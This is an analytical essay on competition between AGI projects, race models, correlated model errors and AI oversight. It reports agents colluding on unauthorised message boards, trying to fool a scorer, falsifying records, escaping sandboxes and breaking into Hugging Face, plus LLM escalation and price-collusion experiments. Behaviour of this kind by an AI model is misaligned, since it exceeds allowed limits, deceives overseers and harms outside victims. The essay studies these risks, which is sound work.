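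One careless competitor can make the others less careful. In another version of the model, some states are less concerned about a disaster than others. A very concerned state chooses less safety against such a rival than against one that shares its concern. A new project with low standards is therefore dangerous even if it never builds an AGI.

The size of the gap between rivals also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader, so a smaller gap could remove a reason for caution. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. More projects might make that kind of race safer by narrowing the gap, if they did not also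 make it faster.

### What people know and what AGIs know

Race models are about what developers know, whereas the measures "less information about rivals" and "uncertainty about position" limit what AGIs know. If developers shared facts with each other, internet restrictions alone would not hide those facts from the AGIs, since an AGI that does a project's research or writes its reports will probably see most of what the managers see. The managers would have to keep their estimates of rivals on paper or on isolated computers, and even then the AGI might work out a lot from news reports and chip sales.

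Secrecy between projects is easier, but it leaves developers uncertain about their position too. This closely resembles the case in the race models where each team knows only its own capability, so a weak team suspects that it is behind and takes risks to catch up. The table for Armstrong's model shows that, with two teams, this uncertainty raises the risk from 42% to 56% when skill matters little but lowers it from 10% to 3% when skill matters a lot.

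States may also misread their rivals' actions. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side sees as reasonable hedging may look like aggression to another, and that groups within a single government may interpret the same uncertainty differently. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's conclusion that these measures are probably harmless is therefore reasonable only if people can confine the uncertainty to the AGIs, or if ignorance makes developers more careful.

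### Which kinds of openness help

Openness seems like an easy way to get more competitors. If a leading project publishes its methods and source code, other groups can catch up without repeating the work. Bostrom expects that developers would then differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them would be close to the front. That would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI.

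A close race also makes it harder to slow down. Suppose developers can finish an AI's controls only after building the rest of it, and need six more months to do so. A project with a year's lead can stop and do the work, but one with a month's lead would lose its place to a competitor that might skip it. Bostrom gives another example in which a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so only a developer with a large lead could use it without falling behind. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

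If attacks take weeks, the second AGI survives only if it is at most weeks behind the first. But a leader whose nearest rival is weeks behind has almost no time to stop and fix its own AGI. Any measure that shortens the lag enough to make a multipolar outcome possible may therefore also make each AGI less likely to be aligned.

Bostrom does not reject openness in general. His view depends on what projects share.

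| What projects share | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and source code | Less risk of monopoly | A tighter race, with less chance to pause | Less costly early, more dangerous near the end |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Outsiders can find problems that developers miss | Other technical secrets may leak | Clearly good if little else leaks |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | A tighter race in some models | Mixed |
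| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust each other | No major danger stressed | Generally good |

A project could publish freely now and stop when AGI is close. That would avoid much of the danger, but then nobody could treat its early openness as a promise to share advanced AI later, and that promise is one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

Shared code may also make AGIs more alike, because each project would be more likely to copy the same design, along with any flaw in its controls. But openness might also allow more separate developers to build AGIs, so Bostrom thinks its overall effect on variety is unclear. Using shared code to increase the number of projects may therefore not make AGIs more varied.

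Some of Bostrom's other suggestions would ease the race without adding competitors. Developers could own shares in each other, do research together or promise to share the benefits of AI. In Armstrong's model, each would lower e, because a team would lose less when a rival succeeded. They would help whether the result was one AGI or several.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Some people want their country to race because they think the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes racing a mistake. A rival that expected to lose its independence would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower would also be extremely dangerous to the state that built it if that state lost control.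 Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could gain enough power to end democracy at home.

Their argument favours close competition in one respect, because a rival that thinks it can still win has less reason to start a war. So a shorter lag might make a preventive attack less likely, even though it also makes developers more likely to skip safety work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice between racing and holding back as a game between two states. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then lower two of them to account for the dangers of a race and the chance that the winner would not dominate.

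| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Own state races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing no longer dominates under the changed payoffs. But a state that thinks its rival might race still does better by racing, as long as its choice doesn't affect the rival's. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, and loses nothing if the rival holds back.

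The best reply to the case against racing is that if a rival is going to race anyway, holding back does little to prevent the dangers and may let the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

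The size of that influence matters. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of racing if the state holds back and an 80% chance if it races. With the lowered payoffs, holding back is worth 2.1 on average and racing is worth 1.4. If the rival's chance of racing is 30% either way, racing is worth 2.4, more than holding back. According to the paper, only the order of its payoffs matters, so these figures only illustrate how much its argument depends on influencing the rival.

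They also argued in 2025 that states were not yet racing, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, staff still moved between laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. This is some evidence that a race between governments is avoidable, but companies can race without any government telling them to.

Supporters of racing also argue that safety research needs advanced AI. Researchers learn more from studying stronger systems, and those systems may be able to do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI. Racing also makes it harder to act on what they find, since a test that reveals a dangerous AI is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

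### Secrecy and verification

Katzke and Futerman think the choice of whether to race is closer to a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Suppose the dangers of racing reduce the payoff to 2 for a state that races while its rival holds back, and the other payoffs stay at their lowered values. Racing is then the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race.

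Secrecy could push a state past that point. A state might put the chance at 40% if it could inspect its rival's work, and hold back. If it couldn't, it might put the chance at 60% and race. A race could therefore start even if neither state wanted one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states could check whether others were keeping an agreement. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and inspections have worked best under those conditions. That may be too optimistic, because a company can train a general system, sell it to ordinary businesses and use the same system to help build its successor.

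Secrecy is also dangerous if states rely on threats instead of agreements. Under a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others, states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack any project that tried. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous AI there. Such a mistake would be more likely if the rival hid its work.

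Inspectors might be able to check an agreement without revealing who is ahead. They could count each project's chips, confirm that it had done the required safety tests and report only whether it had stayed within the limits. Projects would learn whether their rivals were keeping the rules, but not how capable those rivals' AGIs were. The inspectors would need to keep their detailed findings from every AGI.

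This arrangement works best when the same rules apply to everyone, but some agreements depend on knowing who is ahead and by how much. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far apart the two sides are. If that gap were secret, negotiators might not know whether such a deal was possible.

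## Experiments and incidents: groups of AI systems and cyber defence

The race and timing models rest on three guesses about how AI systems would behave: that AGIs from different projects might fail independently, that rival AGIs would monitor each other, and that a defender might be ready before an attacker strikes. Researchers can test rough versions of all three on today's systems. None of those systems is a power-seeking AGI in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sense, so the tests are better at showing which guesses look doubtful than at supplying numbers for the models.

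### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Having several AGIs protects people much less if the AGIs all fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Two models guessing at random would sometimes pick the same wrong answer. If real models do so far more often, they probably share something that misleads them, such as similar training data.

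The answers came from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Both wrong with the same answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random guessing would predict. If this excess agreement comes from joint mistakes with a common cause, and the models guess independently the rest of the time, about 40% of the joint mistakes on Helm and about 34% of those on the Hugging Face leaderboard would have a common cause.

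Picking models from different companies only slightly reduces how often they agree when both are wrong. Sharing a developer raises that agreement rate by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy also raises it, and on Helm it has a larger effect than sharing a developer. Two models of average accuracy agree on about 60% of their joint mistakes there, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%.

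This evidence weakens the case for more AGI projects. The newcomers that could make a difference are the highly capable ones close behind the leader, and they also appear most likely to share its mistakes.

The figures probably overstate how much the models' errors share a common cause. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would tend to choose the same ones. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, accurate models will also agree on correct answers that are marked as mistakes. Exam questions also test knowledge rather than goals. Two AGIs could make the same factual errors and still have very different goals, or know different facts and have the same bad goal.

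Kim and Garg's team also simulated a job market in which each of twenty firms interviews its favourite quarter of the applicants. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model drawn at random from a set of twenty, about 20% got none, roughly as many as if five or six firms had chosen at random. Some firms drew the same model, and some applicants really were a poor fit for the job, so not all of the overlap in rejections is error. Still, the result shows that twenty separate decision-makers can offer much less variety than their number suggests.

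### When one model checks another

Developers increasingly use one AI to check another, because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether this works when the two are alike. They started from a measure of similarity that allows for the agreement any two accurate models would show by chance:

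similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are actually right or wrong together on 91% of questions, they exceed chance agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and Strüber's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

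Nine models then marked the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Meta model. The Meta model was more accurate, getting 51% right on the multiple-choice version against the small Qwen model's 41%. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked.

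In a separate experiment with 12 pairs of models, a strong model learned more from a weaker one's answers when the two were less alike. Variety therefore seems to help with both supervision and training. This supports the earlier suggestion that people would catch a misaligned AGI more easily if AGIs differed. Variety would then reduce the chance of an AGI escaping human control, as well as helping if one did. But Goel and colleagues also report that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, the models used to check other systems would be least varied when those systems were most dangerous.

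None of this measures whether models have the same dispositions, which matters more for takeover. The evidence on that question is weaker. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. Agents are models that can use a computer and work through many steps on their own. According to METR, Anthropic's agents have also escaped from closed test environments to cheat on tasks. So competing companies may be training similar bad habits into their systems. But a list of incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave, and similar behaviour can have different causes.

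### Fighting and colluding in simple games

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes three ways groups of AIs can go wrong: they can fight, collude against people's interests, or fail to coordinate. Experiments have produced both fighting and collusion, sometimes between copies of the same model.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models by having copies of each one run eight imaginary countries. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, even though each was dealing only with copies of itself, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices for competing firms. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

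In both experiments, the agents' roles seem to have mattered more than their design. Copies of the same model fought when they played rival countries, and competitors kept prices high when they all profited from it. These models are now old, and they worked only with words and numbers. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents did real damage outside a laboratory.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

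OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had unintentionally included many impossible tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and found each other in the process. OpenAI had meant to isolate every agent, but they all used the same internal server to install software, and they began to use it as a message board.

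*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, using about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used a message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

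Most of the agents were looking for clues about the program that would score their work. They expected it to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. This was part of the reason hundreds of agents broke into another company, but OpenAI was not running any such check.

OpenAI's technical report shows how many chances there were to stop them.

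| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving each other notes on the internal server |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the notes, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | The server fails, OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of it, makes repairs and resumes its cyber tests |
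| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect the attack with its own agents |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the experimental model and its close relatives |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, 23 days had passed since the alert in June and about eight weeks since the first sighting of the notes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's report, the managers in charge of security did not understand what the message board meant when they investigated in early July.

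### Why no agent raised the alarm

None of the 1,200 agents alerted a person to the plot. If each had had an independent 0.5% chance of doing so, there would have been a 99.8% chance that at least one did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others wrote that they had nobody to report to.

A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had suggested the plan accepted the veto. But of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, often after noting that Hugging Face was outside the limits of their task. One wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

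Many agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. Some did experiments likely to ruin their own runs, and more senior agents recruited volunteers for these experiments from agents with little working time left. Wijk and colleagues saw almost no free-riding.

These agents had little reason to compete, since one agent could pass its test without making another fail. AGIs fighting for control would have reason to compete, so the incident is poor evidence about rivals, but much better evidence about a single project that runs many copies of an AI. It would be a mistake to count those copies as separate AGIs if they act as one coalition. Having several AGIs would do little to protect people if the AGIs sided with one another.

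Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, so using a second model did not solve the problem. But OpenAI made both models, and it trains its models to work with other agents when it gives them a tool for doing so. The company thinks this training carried over to settings where it had not authorised cooperation. During one training run behind the experimental model, agents increasingly shared information they should not have, and the training rewarded them for it. It is unknown whether agents from two competing companies would have trusted each other as quickly. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, other companies' agents have also built unauthorised message boards, which suggests that they would at least have recognised one.

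The investigation also had limits. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. The transcripts were so long that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. The marking experiment showed the same weakness.

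### What the case shows about detecting and disabling an AGI

In some ways these agents were easy to catch. They discussed their plans openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read, seldom tried to hide anything from people, and were so active that they crashed a server. A strategic AGI that wanted power would have more reason to avoid notice and would be better at it. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. Those investigators found were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, but a more careful AGI might falsify the records that people depend on.

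On the other hand, OpenAI had better tools than it used. In later trials, an automatic reviewer that it offers to customers would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. The models were also more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems when given the instructions and software that OpenAI's products use. These are the company's own early results, from tests it designed after the event. If they are correct, a developer could raise its chance of catching an AGI quite cheaply by watching its research systems as closely as its products. It could also give agents a simple way to report each other, which these agents lacked.

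Tracing the attack took records from two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI was responsible but that nobody knew which model it used. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents after finding Hugging Face passwords among files they had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those passwords. If either company had kept quiet, the search could have taken much longer, which is a practical drawback of secrecy between projects. More projects would also make tracing harder, because a victim would have more suspects and each would have to search its own systems honestly.

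Turning the agents off was easier than finding them, because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers. But staff at first overlooked the last related copy, and shut it down nine days after the discovery. On 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents, agents running a different OpenAI model came across some of the material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the internal server. An AGI could therefore benefit from the work of one that people had already shut down. If several projects share servers, software or data, their AGIs could also help one another in this way without ever existing at the same time.

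### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

In contests such as the search for software flaws, attackers may have the advantage at first and lose it to defenders as both sides invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) calls this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker strikes. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

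| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Better tools hurt the defender at first, because the attacker finds more flaws while the defender still misses most of them. The defender regains its original level of security only when both sides find nearly all the flaws. AI tools could therefore make the world less secure for some years and more secure afterwards. If AGI arrives during the less secure years, the leader will have its best chance of disabling its rivals when people are also least able to protect themselves.

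If a head start lets the defender find 99% of the flaws while the attacker still finds only half, the attacker's chance of success falls from 99.7% to about 10%. This is the case for giving defenders a new model before anyone else.

Similarity between models could help defenders. The table assumes that the two sides search independently, but if both use the same model, they may find mostly the same flaws. A defender that uses the model first would then remove nearly every flaw an attacker could later find with it. None of the similarity studies tested this on software flaws, so it is only a plausible guess. It suggests that two of the eight measures conflict, because the more AGIs differ, the more likely an attacker is to find flaws that the defender's tools have missed.

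### Can defenders find and fix flaws fast enough?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. This is good evidence that a defence head start is technically possible. But an attacker only needs to find flaws, so for the 11 planted flaws that the systems found but did not repair, they would have been more useful to an attacker than to a defender.

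Software repairs also protect users only after they are installed. Suppose vetted defenders get a new model 120 days before attackers have one as good. If the defenders need 60 days to find and repair the flaws, and users take another 90 to install the repairs, attackers have a month in which many systems are still vulnerable. Published repairs may even help attackers by showing where the flaws were.

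OpenAI's repairs in early July show how little fixing known flaws can help. The company closed the routes that the agents had used and resumed its tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were exploiting another flaw in the same server, one that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker had known about. OpenAI's situation was near the top of the table, where fixing one flaw leaves many others.

The company now recommends several separate layers of protection. If three independent controls each fail 10% of the time, all three will fail only once in a thousand attempts. But if they all depend on one server, as OpenAI's agents and some of its controls did, a single failure can defeat all three at once. Independence matters for AGIs for the same reason.

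Hugging Face had more success using AI for its own defence. An AI system that sorts through security signals first spotted the intrusion, and other models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction by the company, with about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Few human teams could have followed that many actions quickly enough to help.

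The defenders were still slower than the attackers. The agents went from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The last action the company recovered came roughly 46 hours after the agents first ran commands on its systems. A real break-in is much messier than the timing model, but this one fits Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's guess that defence would take longer than attack. If they are right, more projects may not help at all until defence gets faster.

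Safety rules can also slow defenders down. When Hugging Face gave its records of the attack to leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. The investigators at OpenAI had the same problem until OpenAI switched off the blocks for them, which Wijk and colleagues call crucial to their work.

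Programmes that give trusted defenders early or less restricted access are meant to prevent this. They could give a hospital or a power company the same help that OpenAI gave its investigators, without offering it to everyone. Their weakness is that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. If only a few large companies qualify, small ones stay exposed, and an AGI needs only one poorly defended network to find computers it can use. If nearly everyone qualifies, attackers will get access too. Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines before an attack begins. That is sensible for a single company, but it relies on powerful models that anyone can download, and attackers can run those without any safeguards.

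## The record of AI developers: leads, caution and pauses

AI developers had much smaller leads over one another in 2026 than in 2023, so their record gives some evidence about the side effects of close competition. Race models predict that close competitors will hurry and take less care, and the record partly fits this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cited its competitors when it gave up a promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed its next model without waiting for them to do the same.

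### How far apart the leading models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, until February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period was just over three months.

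These figures are for individual models. When the leading company releases a better model, its old model loses the top spot but the company keeps the lead, so companies may stay ahead for longer than seven weeks.

Other developers are months behind. The table combines three of Epoch AI's comparisons, including two from *Open-weight models*. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.

| Models | How far behind |
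|---|---|
| Open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months in October 2026 |
| Chinese models, overall | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Open-weight models may be further behind than the first row suggests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's overall figure, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. But the paper also warns that people often run open-weight models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap.

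### Why product gaps are a rough guide to lag time

The gap between two product releases can be much longer or shorter than the lag between two AGIs, partly because companies choose when to release a product. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. If a rival had finished an equally good model in April and released it in May, the rival would have appeared to the public to be a month ahead, even though Anthropic had finished its model two months earlier.

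Followers may also learn from the leader's products. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. The gap was shorter for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, four months after OpenAI released a preview of its own. A project that kept its AGI secret would give followers nothing to study, so the lag between AGIs could be longer than today's gaps.

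The lag could also change quickly once AI does much of the research. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

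Suppose a rival is four months behind the leading company and both double their research speed. The rival then needs two months to reach the leader's present level. But if only the leader doubles its speed, after half a year the rival will be ten months behind at its own pace. Faster research can make a multipolar outcome more or less likely, depending on which companies speed up.

Even a seven-week lead might be too long for the second AGI to survive. If its defence took 10 days, the leader would win with any attack that took less than 59 days.

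Adding projects shortens this lag only if some of them reach the frontier. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese developers have therefore increased the number of groups that might one day release an AGI, but they have not taken the lead or directly shortened the lag between the top two American companies.

### Do new competitors make others hurry?

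DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 may be a weak test of whether a newcomer makes other developers hurry. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. If they are right, R1 probably took little business from the leaders. They think the newer open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich, so newcomers may put more pressure on the leaders now than R1 did.

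It is hard to show that DeepSeek's R1 made American companies work faster. They were already competing with each other, and no one can observe how fast they would have worked without R1.

Anthropic's founders hoped that adding another AI company would make the existing ones safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this strategy a "race to the top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

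The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. In his view, Anthropic encourages others to be safer but also to race towards superintelligence, and its own standards are far too low to justify the extra speed. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but thinks the effect is weaker.

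Some evidence supports Amodei's side. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI soon promised the same. This case suggests that a careful developer can make its competitors more careful, the reverse of the effect a careless one has in the race models.

However, nobody can observe how safe or fast the industry would have been without Anthropic, and Amodei has an obvious interest in thinking that his company helped. Even if he is right, a government that paid for three new projects could not be sure they would be careful.

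### How competition changed a promise to pause

Anthropic's safety rules are the clearest example of a developer weakening a commitment because of its rivals. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, an earlier version required Anthropic to pause training if its models improved faster than its safety procedures.

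The company dropped this promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes two reasons for the change:

- If Anthropic slowed down and others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead. Anthropic would also lose some of its ability to do safety research.
- The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

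Only the first reason is mainly about competition. Even a company with no rivals might avoid declaring a model dangerous if doing so meant it had to stop work. Competition clearly contributed to the change, but it doesn't explain all of it.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its rules and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi says Anthropic abandoned commitments including its promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

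A promise to pause that depends on having a lead weakens as competitors catch up. Suppose a company will pause only if it leads by at least ten weeks, and its lead is equally likely to be any length up to 14 weeks. It will be willing to pause 29% of the time. If new competitors cut the longest possible lead to 12 weeks, that share falls to 17%, and if they cut it to ten weeks, the share falls to zero.

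Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, like *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). But the following months showed that a weaker promise does not always lead to less cautious behaviour.

### What developers promised and what they did

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet.

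Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, competition that brings AGI forward by a year does more harm near the end of the race than at the beginning.

He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first of them by itself:

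1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Other companies quickly supported the general idea but agreed on very few details. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, had described OpenAI's own appeal three days earlier. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a slower pace and promised access for evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the full plan.

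The table separates the main promises of 2026 from what companies said they had done by early December.

| When | Step | Who acted | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Holding back Mythos | Anthropic alone | Done |
| September | Access for outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Partly done |
| September | Pausing training and evaluation of the most capable models | OpenAI alone | Done |
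| September | White House accord on internal controls and audits | Six companies together | Promised, with deadlines ahead |
| November | Delaying the next model's training by at least six weeks | Anthropic alone | Under way |
| November | Waiting 14 days before a new model helps to build its successors | Anthropic alone | Announced |

In every case where a company held back a model or stopped training, it acted alone. The only joint agreement in the table does not require anyone to slow down. Three delays by two companies are far too few to show how developers usually behave, but they show that pausing is possible even under close competition.

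### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI paused after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure.

The length of the pause is also unclear. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, under strict containment. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.) If this ended the September pause, the pause lasted less than a month. But FutureSearch says the interruption began in the summer, so it may be counting an earlier pause too.

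OpenAI says that it increasingly makes decisions like this without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Secrecy between projects creates a practical problem here, because a company that wrongly believes its rivals are careless has less reason to stop.

OpenAI has started publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help create a shared standard. OpenAI wants companies to show that they have enough safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. A shared measure would make such rules easier to apply. It would also let close rivals, and their AGIs, see how close they are, which makes a race more dangerous in some models of AI races.

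### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. He said Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft, and that no incident had caused the delay.

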